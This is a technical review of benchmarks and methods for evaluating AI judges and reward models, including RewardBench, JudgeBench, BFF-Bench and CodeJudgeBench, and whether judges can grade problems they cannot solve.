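The score of 15.3% is below chance, probably because the judge prefers longer answers. In those pairs, the wrong response averages 281 tokens and the right one 116. But many of the longer responses only add accurate quotations from the source, which some readers would welcome, so these pairs test whether a judge follows the researchers' priorities more than whether it can find an error. Without the two conciseness parts, o1 would average about 67%.

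o1's result on unanswerable questions is more worrying. With the responses shown in both orders, it chose the correct refusal both times over an answer that the text did not support in only 48.4% of pairs.

MiniCheck, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to detect unsupported claims, scored 70.4% on faithfulness in summaries, compared with 59.2% for o1. Some of this lead comes from the scoring rule, because MiniCheck scores each response separately and would get 50% by guessing.

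Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check whether six judges had reached their correct verdicts by applying the right criterion. Counting only verdicts that passed this check lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4o scored only 45.8% on the same benchmark, so the check is a rough guide to the judges' reasoning.

### Why the first RewardBench saturated

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores a chosen response above a rejected one. Random guessing would get 50%. Many of the pairs are easy to tell apart. One subset pairs responses from GPT-4-Turbo with responses from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model, and another pairs MT-Bench answers rated 10 with answers rated 1. Small reward models reached 100% on some subsets. ArmoRM, the best reward model in the original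 results, scored 96.9% on chat and 97.3% on reasoning.

ArmoRM scored lower on the Chat Hard section, at 76.8%. LLMBar supplies 419 of that section's 456 pairs. ArmoRM also scored 74.3% on older preference datasets, where disagreement among annotators limits how high any score can go. Including those datasets, at half the weight of the other sections, lowered its overall score from 90.8% to 89.0%.

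Developers may also have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built its successor, *RewardBench 2*, and found that scores on the two benchmarks were less closely related for existing reward models than for those they had trained themselves. They suggest that developers' focus on the first benchmark could explain the difference.

### One right answer among four

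RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished requests from real users. Except in the Ties section, each prompt has one right response and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25%. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six section scores.

| Section | Prompts | What is wrong with the rejected responses | Source of the label | Best score in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
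| Factuality | 475 | Factual errors, often deep in the text | Agreement between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 87.2% |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | They break a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program, with manual checks | 66.3% |
| Math | 183 | Wrong answer | Majority vote of model answers, with manual checks | 89.8% |
| Safety | 450 | They comply with a harmful request | GPT-4o with written rules, with manual checks | 96.9% |
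| Focus | 495 | They answer a slightly different question | The way the researchers generated them | 98.4% |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to a question with several right ones | Manual checks | 90.6% |

Malik and colleagues report that reward models score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from having four responses instead of two. If a reward model prefers the right response to any single wrong one with probability p, a standard extension of the Bradley-Terry model gives:

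chance of choosing the right response from four = p / (p + 3(1 − p))

A reward model that is right on 90% of pairs would score 75% when choosing between one right response and three wrong ones, even if the responses were no harder to tell apart. This assumes that the model is equally likely to pick each of the wrong responses.

Precise instruction following was the hardest section, even though a short program can check some of these instructions, such as whether a response contains a particular letter. Judges appear to be poor at this kind of exact checking, and a better model of human taste would not help them much with it.

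The factuality labels are less reliable because they record what two language models agreed on. If GPT-4o and Claude both accepted a false statement, a judge that spotted it could be marked wrong. Some of the errors in this section arose naturally, while others came from models that the researchers had told to make subtle mistakes. Reward models were worse at detecting the natural errors. The chat pairs in RM-Bench and many of the pairs in ContextualJudgeBench rely on deliberate errors, so they may overstate how well judges would catch the mistakes that models make unprompted.

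Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B had the highest overall score in 2025, at 84.1%, and the runner-up scored 82.1%. Land and Bikel found signs of contamination in the Skywork reward model, so its lead may be partly due to training on benchmark data.

### Scoring several right answers

The Ties section is unusual because it tests near-ties and clear errors together. A typical prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. A good reward model should give the right answers similar scores and score all of them above every wrong one.

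The metric combines two tests. The reward model passes the first if even its lowest-scored right answer beats its highest-scored wrong answer. It passes the second if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between its highest- and lowest-scored right answers. Two invented sets of scores show the difference:

| Reward model | Red | Green | Violet | Brown (wrong) | Spread among right answers | Gap to the wrong answer |
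|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Second | 5.0 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Both pass the first test, but only the first reward model passes the second. Training with the second reward model would push a model much harder from violet to red than from brown to violet, so the model could end up nearly always saying red for no good reason. A benchmark with only one right answer per prompt would give these two reward models the same score.

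Overall ability doesn't fully determine scores on Ties. Skywork's top reward model scored 81.2%, while an AI judge that ranked third overall scored 90.6%. AI judges that give ratings from 1 to 10 may have an advantage on Ties because the coarse scale makes them likely to rate several right answers equally. The same scale makes them miss small differences elsewhere.

### Human votes and computer code

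*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). It labels some responses by human votes from Chatbot Arena and others by whether they are right or wrong on questions from existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and instruction following.

Malik and colleagues ran 17 of their own reward models on PPE, three of which they classed as weak. The other 14 scored from 59.5% to 63.5% on human votes and from 57.5% to 64.6% on correctness, which is measured on questions with checkable answers. One of the weak models did as well as most of the others on human votes (62.2%) but scored only 54.5% on correctness, so its human-vote score barely showed its weakness.

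*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,352 pairs of responses to three coding tasks: writing a program, repairing a faulty one, and predicting the correct output for a test. The researchers ran each program against a suite of tests and labeled it wrong if it failed any of them. The judges could not run the code. The researchers used newer models to write the programs because earlier coding pairs had become too easy, with Gemini 2.5 Pro close to perfect on those from JudgeBench. Every judge did substantially worse on the new pairs.

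Jiang and colleagues graded difficulty by how many leading models judged a pair correctly. They rated 39% of the program-writing pairs hard, 40% of the repair pairs and 59% of the test-prediction pairs. A test prediction gives only an input and an output, with no working, so the judge has to solve the problem itself. Among the program-writing pairs, 53% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Pro were hard, compared with 22% of those written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If Gemini was among the judges, difficulty spotting its own mistakes could explain part of that difference.

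Models that reason at length did best, but their accuracy could still change substantially when the programs were reordered. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of AI judges in software engineering, also describes existing code judges as sensitive to the choice of model, the task format and the prompt.

### Comparing scores across benchmarks

In the table below, a dash marks a missing figure. The 2026 scores come from *Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash written guidance for each section. They derived the guidance from 100 labeled examples per section and tested the model on the rest.

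| Benchmark | Type of pair | Source of the label | Chance level | Best original score | Latest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | Follows the instruction, or looks good but doesn't | Experts | 50% | 85.4% (GPT-4) | 87.6% on Chat Hard, which is mostly LLMBar (June 2026) |
| RM-Bench | Small error, with style varied | Answer keys, tests and human checks | 50% | 70.1% | 71.2% (2025) |
| ContextualJudgeBench | Better or worse use of a source text | Human annotations and deliberate changes | 25% | 55.3% (o1) | – |
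| RewardBench | Mixed, many with a large gap | Existing datasets and human checks | 50% | 89.0%, or 90.8% without older datasets | 93.8% without older datasets (June 2026) |
| RewardBench 2 | One right response, three wrong | Programs, models and manual checks | 25%, except Ties | 84.1%, or 84.7% without Ties | 86.8% without Ties (June 2026) |
| PPE, human votes | Two chatbot responses | Arena visitors | 50% | – | 63.5% (2025) |
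| PPE, correctness | Right and wrong responses | Answer keys and tests | 50% | – | 64.6% (2025) |
| CodeJudgeBench | Working and faulty code or tests | Tests and known outputs | 50% | – | – |

The 2025 figures for RM-Bench and PPE are the best among the 17 reward models that Malik and colleagues trained, so leading models may well do better.

Scores in different rows can't be compared directly. A judge that can identify the right answer on 40% of items and guesses at random on the rest would score 70% where chance is 50%, but 55% on ContextualJudgeBench or RewardBench 2, where chance is 25%. If it chose by appearance instead of guessing, it would score 40% on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response looks better. The benchmarks also selected their pairs differently. For example, LLMBar kept pairs that ChatGPT misjudged, which may not be as hard for a newer judge.

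The newest scores also depend on giving the judge each benchmark's criteria. Without the written guidance, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 68.3% on RewardBench 2 and scored 68.0% on safety, compared with 96.4% on safety with the guidance. Such a large gain from instructions alone suggests that the model could already identify harmful responses but lacked the benchmark's criteria for choosing the correct response.

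### Do benchmark scores predict the quality of trained models?

How well a benchmark score predicts a reward model's performance in practice depends on how developers use the model. In best-of-N sampling, a model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, which is close to what the benchmarks test. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt in seven sets of tasks. The average quality of the chosen responses correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' RewardBench 2 scores.

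Training is different because the responses change as the model learns. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B, an open model. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that makes highly scored responses more likely. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine sets of tasks.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
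|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the Tulu family, with matching prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but weak on the benchmark | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| From the Tulu family, with other prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| From Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

RewardBench 2 identified reward models that were bad enough to harm training. But among the nine reward models in the first row, higher scores did not go with better training results (the correlation is about −0.25, which means little with nine models). The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9%, raised Tulu's average by only 0.4 points.

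The reward models based on Llama were also the best at choosing among Tulu's responses, so an inability to rank those responses cannot explain why they trained it badly. They may have been less reliable on the new responses Tulu produced during training, but the experiment doesn't test this. The results cover one small model. Other accuracy benchmarks, including RM-Bench and PPE, showed the same pattern.

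RM-Bench's own evidence is more favorable but much weaker. Liu and colleagues used four reward models to train other models with PPO, and found a correlation of 0.55 between the reward models' RM-Bench scores and the trained models' performance on mathematics, code and safety. For RewardBench scores, the correlation was 0.21. The reported p-values, 0.07 and 0.51, are consistent with a sample of 12 points, presumably four models on three kinds of task. With so few points, the difference between the correlations could easily be chance. The researchers also used the hard score for mathematics and safety but the normal score for code, and this choice gave them some freedom to find a good fit.

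To decide which measurements belong in PPE, Frick and colleagues trained models with different reward models and had people compare the results on a public voting platform. This more direct test measures whether users like the trained model, but users can miss the same subtle errors as the reward model.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that a reward model doesn't have to be perfect to train a good model. The nine Tulu reward models fit that view, since the weakest trained a model as good as the strongest did. But an average over nine sets of tasks could hide a change in how often the trained model makes hard-to-see errors, and none of these experiments measured those errors separately.

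## Can a judge grade a problem it cannot solve?

Checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but could quickly check that 83 times 97 works. A judge comparing two responses may also be shown the right answer and the working behind it, which a solver would have to produce. A judge might therefore be able to grade problems much harder than those it can solve.

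But a judge may grade by working out its own answer and looking for the response that matches. If its answer is wrong, it may reject the right response, and if the other response makes the same mistake, it will probably choose that one. Some answers are also harder to check than a multiplication. In the JudgeBench pair about channel capacity, a judge would need to know how to set up the problem to see that one response used the wrong signal power.

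### Grading with an answer key

In an early test in 2023, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare two models' answers to ten mathematics questions, showing it each pair in both orders. Its grading failed in 14 of the 20 cases. It failed in 6 when the prompt told it to solve the problem first, and in only 3 when it received a reference answer that it had written separately, before seeing the responses. GPT-4 could apparently solve most of these problems, but the responses misled it, as they did when it copied the miscount in the integer problem. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge grades problems it can't solve.

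GPT-4 also wrote the reference answers that MT-Bench supplies for its mathematics and reasoning questions. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) checked all 40 by hand and found 15 were wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 made a sign error, got 0, and concluded that the three points lie on a line.

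Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added a harder benchmark, BFF-Bench (Business and Finance Fundamentals). It has 160 questions in 80 two-turn conversations. Human experts wrote the reference answers, and each question took about an hour to create. In one question, a company leases telephones for two years from April 2023, paying $3,000 up front and $9,000 at the end of each year. The $21,000 total is spread evenly over the lease, so the expense for 2023 is nine months' share, or $7,875. A judge that doesn't know this accounting rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company paid that year.

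Six models each answered the 200 questions, producing 1,200 responses. Three analysts with degrees in finance marked each response as correct, incorrect or "not sure", and a single error made a response incorrect. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the roughly 13% of cases where the analysts did not settle on correct or incorrect. This left 1,036 responses for pointwise grading and 604 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. In one dropped case from the published *No Free Labels* data, GPT-4o explained two types of pension plan, and one analyst marked the response correct while the other two were not sure.

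Five of the six models then served as judges. Each judged every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changed with the order counted as a tie. The table shows how well the judges agreed with the analysts on pairs (Cohen's kappa), split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was tested.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference | Answered incorrectly: no reference | Own reference | Human reference |
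|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi 4 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the analysts much less on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves than on questions they had answered correctly. Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, did badly on both groups. But all five judges did better than chance even on questions they had got wrong, with 95% margins of error that exclude zero. If there were no ties, a kappa of 0.28 would mean choosing the right response 64% of the time.

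A judge that answered a question incorrectly once might answer it correctly on another attempt, so the right-hand half of the table probably includes some questions the judge can often solve. Agreement could be lower on questions the judge cannot solve.

Human references made the largest difference on questions the judges had answered incorrectly. Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with good references can outperform a strong judge with references written by a model. Their results support this for pointwise grading, where Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached a kappa of 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own references reached 0.52. In pairwise grading, GPT-4o with its own references scored higher than Qwen with human references (0.64 versus 0.56), though Qwen still beat GPT-4o with no reference (0.47).

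These results may make the human references look slightly better than they are, because the analysts had the same references when they marked the responses. A mistake in a reference could lead the analysts and the judge to agree on the wrong mark. The experts verified each BFF-Bench reference at least twice, so such mistakes are probably rare.

Even with a good reference available, AI judges did better than simple similarity measures. Krumdick and colleagues tried choosing the response most similar to the human reference, and the best of six similarity measures reached a kappa of 0.38. The worst AI judge reached 0.50 and the best 0.87.

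### References that are wrong or written by the judge

Using a judge's own answer as the reference costs less than having a human write one, but it generally helps only if the answer is correct. When GPT-4o used its own answers, its kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.78 on the questions it had answered correctly and fell from 0.28 to 0.14 on the others. The other four judges also improved on the first group and got worse on the second. Most of the declines were small compared with their margins of error, though, and in pointwise grading four of the five judges did slightly better with their own incorrect answers than with no reference.

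The judges had also written some of the responses they graded, which may exaggerate the pattern on pairs. A judge's reference was probably the same text as its earlier response. If so, some pairs on the questions it got wrong consisted of the correct response and a copy of the judge's own wrong reference.

*Do Before You Judge* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) recommends having a judge use its own answer as a reference. It found that this makes models' judging ability correlate more strongly with their ability to answer, so evaluators can choose a judge by how well it solves the problems. But this doesn't help with the problems that the chosen judge gets wrong. For GPT-4o in the table above, using its own answer as a reference widened the gap between the two groups of questions from 0.23 to 0.64.

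Krumdick and colleagues also tested deliberately wrong references. They edited the human references to reach a different answer in the same style, and compared the edited versions with several alternatives on questions GPT-4o had answered correctly.

| Reference | Kappa on all these questions | Where the judge had answered correctly | Where the judge had answered incorrectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a human | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
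| GPT-4o's answer, which people had verified | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Reference for an unrelated question | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The difference between human references and verified GPT-4o answers was not statistically significant, so people may be able to check a model's answers instead of writing their own. A wrong reference was worse than none. It lowered agreement on questions that the judges could answer, where kappa fell from 0.56 to 0.22, mostly because judges rejected correct responses that contradicted the reference. In a few cases a judge identified the reference as wrong and disregarded it.

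Overruling the reference is useful when the reference is wrong, but a judge can also trust its own knowledge too much. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, 2026) describes judges that grade incorrectly because of what they already know, even though they have a reference.

Good references also reduced the judges' bias towards their own responses. On average, judges wrongly accepted their own incorrect responses more often than those of other models. The gap was especially large when judges had no reference or one they had written themselves, and smaller when they had a human reference.

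### Could difficult questions explain the link?

A judge may do badly on questions it has answered incorrectly because those questions are hard for anyone to grade. The errors in the responses may be subtler, for example, or the correct responses less clear. Success at solving and success at judging would then be correlated even if neither depended on the other.

The results with human references are good evidence against this as the main explanation. When GPT-4o had these references, its kappa on pairs was 0.80 for questions it had answered incorrectly and 0.86 for the others, so responses to the questions it got wrong were not much harder to grade once it had the answer.

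JudgeBench offers similar evidence. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell much more than the other judges' scores on pairs built from questions it had answered inconsistently. If those questions were simply harder to grade, all the judges' scores should have fallen about as much. But Claude had also written the responses, and a model might be especially likely to rate its own mistakes as correct. A cleaner test would compare two judges of similar overall ability on questions that only one of them can solve, using responses that neither wrote.

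Pointwise grading is a less reliable test of the link because the two groups of questions have different shares of correct responses. Most of the other models probably also fail the questions that GPT-4o gets wrong. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 80% of correct responses and 80% of incorrect ones. Its kappa is 0.60 if half the responses are correct but 0.35 if only 10% are, even though its accuracy is 80% in both cases. The pairs in the first table avoid this problem because each has exactly one correct response.

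The same effect can make a judge look better overall than it does on either group of questions. In pointwise grading without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was 0.46 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.21 on the rest, but 0.48 overall. A judge can get some of that overall agreement by recognizing that a question is hard and rejecting most responses to it.

### Solving and judging on JudgeBench

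Tan and colleagues tested the link between solving and judging by having four models solve the JudgeBench questions as well as judge the pairs of responses. When judging, the models had to write their own answers before comparing the responses.

| Model | All: solving | All: judging | Mathematics: solving | Mathematics: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
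| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

The published results give Llama's solving score as 63.3% in mathematics and 67.9% in reasoning, but the two figures appear to be swapped. There are 56 mathematics questions and 98 reasoning questions, so the percentages match whole numbers of correct answers only if Llama solved 38 mathematics questions (67.9%) and 62 reasoning questions (63.3%). With that correction, Llama judges just one more mathematics question correctly than it solves.

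The overall scores for solving and judging are close, and Tan and colleagues take this as evidence that the two abilities are highly correlated. Across four models, this mostly shows that better models do better at both. It doesn't establish that a model judges well on the same questions it solves. GPT-4o's solving score also depends partly on how they chose the questions. They used questions that GPT-4o had answered inconsistently, so it should get roughly half of them right.

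The two scores also have different baselines. A model that has no idea how to write a program will almost never pass the tests, but a judge that guesses at random still gets 25% of pairs under JudgeBench's rule. To see what matching scores would imply, suppose a judge can only solve the problem and pick the response that agrees with its answer. Let s be the chance that it solves the problem and m the chance that, if it fails, its answer matches the incorrect response. If its answer matches neither response, it guesses separately in each order:

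expected score = s + (1 − s)(1 − m) / 4

For GPT-4o, this gives a range of 54.6% to 65.9%, depending on m, and its actual score was 56.6%. Gemini's overall score is also within its range, and Claude's and Llama's are slightly below theirs. The overall scores are therefore about what these models would achieve if they could only solve problems and match answers, with no separate ability to check someone else's work.

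Mathematics may be an exception. GPT-4o scored 75.0%, above the 69.2% maximum it could reach by solving and matching, and Gemini scored 64.3%, above its maximum of 53.1%. The differences are about three pairs for GPT-4o and six for Gemini, so they could be due to chance, but they are consistent with the models sometimes finding an error in a solution without being able to produce a correct one.

In coding, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly. Claude wrote a working program for 88.1% of the problems but identified the working program in only 64.3% of pairs. Comparing the responses with its own answer probably helps a judge less here, because two correct programs can look very different and a faulty one may fail only on an unusual input. GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. Asking it to write its own answer first, which the plain prompt doesn't do, raised its mathematics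 score from 66.1% to 75.0% but lowered its coding score from 61.9% to 59.5%, a difference of one pair.

Training may let a model check answers that it would struggle to produce. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.3%, and Tan and colleagues conclude from this that a specialized verifier trained from a weak model can judge a stronger one. They did not measure how many of the questions the small model could solve, so it is unclear how much better it is at judging answers than at producing them.

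### Having the answer and still grading badly

If judges struggle only because they cannot solve the problem, they should do well once they have a correct solution. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a reference solution and a step-by-step marking scheme for each of 14 high-school exam problems in topics such as trigonometry and sequences. The judges graded 224 real students' answers, and the study compared their scores with those of expert graders.

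| Judge | Same score as the expert | At least two points off, real students | At least two points off, answers written by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second human grader marked 50 of the students' answers, gave the same score as the first 82% of the time, and was never two points off. So the marking scheme was clear enough for people to apply consistently.

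One student replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x, when it equals sin 2x, and did the rest of the problem with the wrong function. Gemini 3 Pro called this a major error but gave 11 points out of 14 because the later steps followed logically from the mistake, while the expert gave 2. Another student checked only the first few terms of a sequence and then made a mistake in a sum. Gemini noted both faults and gave 10 points, while the expert gave 5.

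Gemini's grading was lenient in a different way when a student found the correct area of a triangle but left out several required steps. It gave full marks on the assumption that the student had done the missing algebra, while the expert gave 9. If that answer were paired with a complete solution, Gemini's pointwise scores could easily tie.

Gemini identified the main error in two of the four cases that Mao and colleagues describe in detail. Because they chose these cases as illustrations, the cases don't show how often a judge finds an error and still gives too high a score. In a review of 64 answers on which Gemini's score was at least two points off, the largest group, 26, involved disagreement about how severely to penalize a mistake. Much of the problem therefore seems to be how judges award partial credit. A judge that misjudges partial credit might still correctly decide which of two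 responses is right.

Neither changing the prompt nor rewriting the answers helped much. When a separate verification step was added to the prompt, the share of Gemini's scores that were at least two points off rose from 28.7% to 34.8%. Qwen 3.5 Plus and Gemini 3 Pro were still below 40% exact agreement when given two graded examples from the same problem. Mao and colleagues also rewrote 72 misgraded answers in a more standard style, but the scores for 88.9% of them were still at least two points off.

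They attribute the gap between students' and models' answers to human errors being more varied and harder for a language model to predict. This would make the findings less relevant to preference pairs, where models usually write both responses. But even on answers written by models, the judges were at least two points off in 12.8% to 43.4% of cases. The study doesn't report whether the judges could solve these 14 problems without help, although models of this generation are very good at high-school mathematics.

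### How many true labels can a judge save?

Evaluators often want to measure how accurate a new model is without checking every response by hand. They can have people label a small sample, use it to estimate the judge's bias, and correct the judge's verdicts on a much larger set:

estimated accuracy = judge's average on the large set + average of (true label − judge's verdict) on the small sample

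*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that when answers are scored as correct or incorrect and the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. This is a serious restriction for new models, which may be better than any available judge.

The limit follows from how closely the judge's verdicts track the true labels. With an unlimited supply of verdicts and the best possible weighting of them, the standard result is:

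labels needed with the judge / labels needed without it = 1 − r²

where r is the correlation between verdicts and true labels. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly, and an evaluator without a judge would need 1,000 true labels to measure this precisely enough. The table shows how many the evaluator would need with different invented judges.

| Share of responses the judge classifies correctly | Type of error | True labels needed |
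|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rejects some correct responses | 556 |
| 90% | Half of each type | 802 |
| 90% | Accepts every incorrect response | 1,000 |
| 98% | Half of each type | 210 |

Even in the best case, half the responses the 90% judge rejects are correct. If the model and the judge became more accurate at the same rate, the number of labels needed would approach 500 but never fall below it. The judge that accepts every incorrect response is also right 90% of the time, but it saves no labels because it gives every response the same verdict. A judge that misses most subtle errors would save almost none. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* reports experiments in which the actual savings were smaller than the theoretical limit.

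In this example, the number of labels saved depends on how accurately the judge grades, whether or not it can solve the problems. A judge may therefore save more than half the labels if it has good references or can check answers it could not have produced. References can also be reused. In *No Free Labels*, 200 references were enough for 1,200 responses, and they would work equally well for a model released later.

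*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach, using estimates of how often the judge accepts correct and incorrect responses. It also allows these rates to differ between groups of responses, which would matter if a judge accepted far more wrong answers on questions it couldn't solve. But these corrections apply to averages. An evaluator who knows that a judge accepts a fifth of incorrect responses, but not which ones, can correct a model's overall score but not the label on a particular preference pair.

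## Do reasoning, sampling and panels of judges help on hard pairs?

To improve a judge's verdicts on particular pairs, developers can have it reason for longer, average several of its answers, or combine it with other judges.

### Reasoning for longer

Tan and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini on JudgeBench at three settings that control how much it reasons before answering. They used the same prompt each time, so the comparison isolates the effect of more reasoning.

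| Part of JudgeBench | Pairs | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Extra pairs right, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 154 | 63.0% | 62.3% | 67.5% | 7 |
| Reasoning | 98 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 89.8% | 20 |
| Mathematics | 56 | 83.9% | 85.7% | 87.5% | 2 |
| Coding | 42 | 83.3% | 92.9% | 100% | 7 |
| All | 350 | 70.6% | 76.6% | 80.9% | 36 |

More than half of the extra pairs are in the reasoning section. A logic puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a judge can get further by reasoning longer. Many knowledge questions depend on facts, and longer reasoning can't supply a fact the model never learned. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which does no extended reasoning, matched o3-mini's medium-effort score on the knowledge questions. Wrong labels may also lower scores, but Land and Bikel flagged only about one in seven knowledge labels, too few to explain most of o3-mini's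 errors.

Extra steps can also make a judge less accurate. Yue and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write a list of criteria from the question alone, then use it to judge the responses. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 57.0% to 50.6%. In a sample of the failures, the most common problem was a missing criterion, often the one that distinguished the responses. Feng and colleagues had found that self-written criteria made judges more consistent, so greater consistency doesn't guarantee better verdicts.

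### Training judges to reason

Developers can also train a judge to reason about responses. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) did this with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's successful outputs more likely. The judge reads a prompt and two responses, writes out its reasoning and names a winner. It receives a reward of 1 if the winner is correct and 0 otherwise. Only the verdict is rewarded directly, but the judges also learned to set out criteria, write their own reference answers and recheck the responses.

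This method needs pairs with a known winner, and the researchers generated 22,000 of them without human labels. About 17,000 start from real user requests. A model produced the worse response by altering the request and answering the altered version. The other 5,000 are mathematics problems, where the worse response has a wrong final answer. The judge saw every pair in both orders. In one variant, it earned the reward only if it picked the better response both times. This cut the share of order-dependent verdicts from 36.8% to 28.7% in a test of the smaller judge.

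The larger judge, J1-70B, gained more percentage points on hard pairs than on easy ones. It was trained from Llama-3.3-70B, and training raised the model's score from 48.6% to 60.0% on JudgeBench and from 85.4% to 93.3% on the original RewardBench, where many pairs have a large quality gap. But the error rate fell by 54% on RewardBench and only 22% on JudgeBench. The RewardBench result may be slightly inflated, because Whitehouse and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep.

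The PPE pairs with right and wrong answers show a similar pattern. Accuracy rose most in mathematics, from 73.1% to 86.0%, even though Llama was already most accurate there. The training problems came from the same mathematics dataset, which may have helped. The smallest gain was on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where accuracy rose from 61.2% to 65.9%.

General training in reasoning may not be enough to make a model a better judge. Another model built from Llama-3.3-70B, trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, scored 46.0% on JudgeBench, slightly below Llama-3.3-70B itself.

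*RM-R1* (2025) combines the two approaches by training judges first on examples of good reasoning, then with reinforcement learning on preference data. The paper reports that these judges beat larger models by up to 4.9% on average. Yue and colleagues found that two 7-billion-parameter versions scored about 77% on the original RewardBench but only 43% and 47% on the harder RewardBench 2, partly because RewardBench 2 has four responses to choose from.

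### Averaging repeated verdicts

When a language model scores a response, it assigns a probability to every possible score, but evaluators usually keep only the most probable one. Suppose a judge gives the first response a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and the second a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The responses tie at 7 if evaluators use the most probable score, but the first wins by 7.4 to 6.6 if they average the scores, weighted by probability.

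Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these two methods using four judges. Averaging was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses separately, without first writing an explanation, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0% to 88.0%.

Nearly all of that gain came from ties. GPT-4o's most probable scores tied on 17% of pairs, and each tie counted as half correct. On those pairs, the average score was higher for the better response 72% of the time, which adds about 3.7 percentage points.

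Asking a judge for a brief explanation before the score often made the average less accurate. After writing an explanation, a judge tends to put most of the probability on one score, so the average adds little information beyond that score. These explanations were much shorter than the reasoning of a model like o3-mini, so the finding doesn't contradict the JudgeBench results.

An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can estimate the average by asking for a score several times. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, excluding its Ties section. The judges scored each of the four responses separately from 1 to 10, with extended reasoning switched off. In some tests, the prompt also included a sentence about what mattered most in the benchmark section being judged, such as factual accuracy. The table gives costs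 relative to scoring each response once with GPT-5.4.

| Judge | Scores per response | Extra criterion | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | No | 71.7% | 1.0 |
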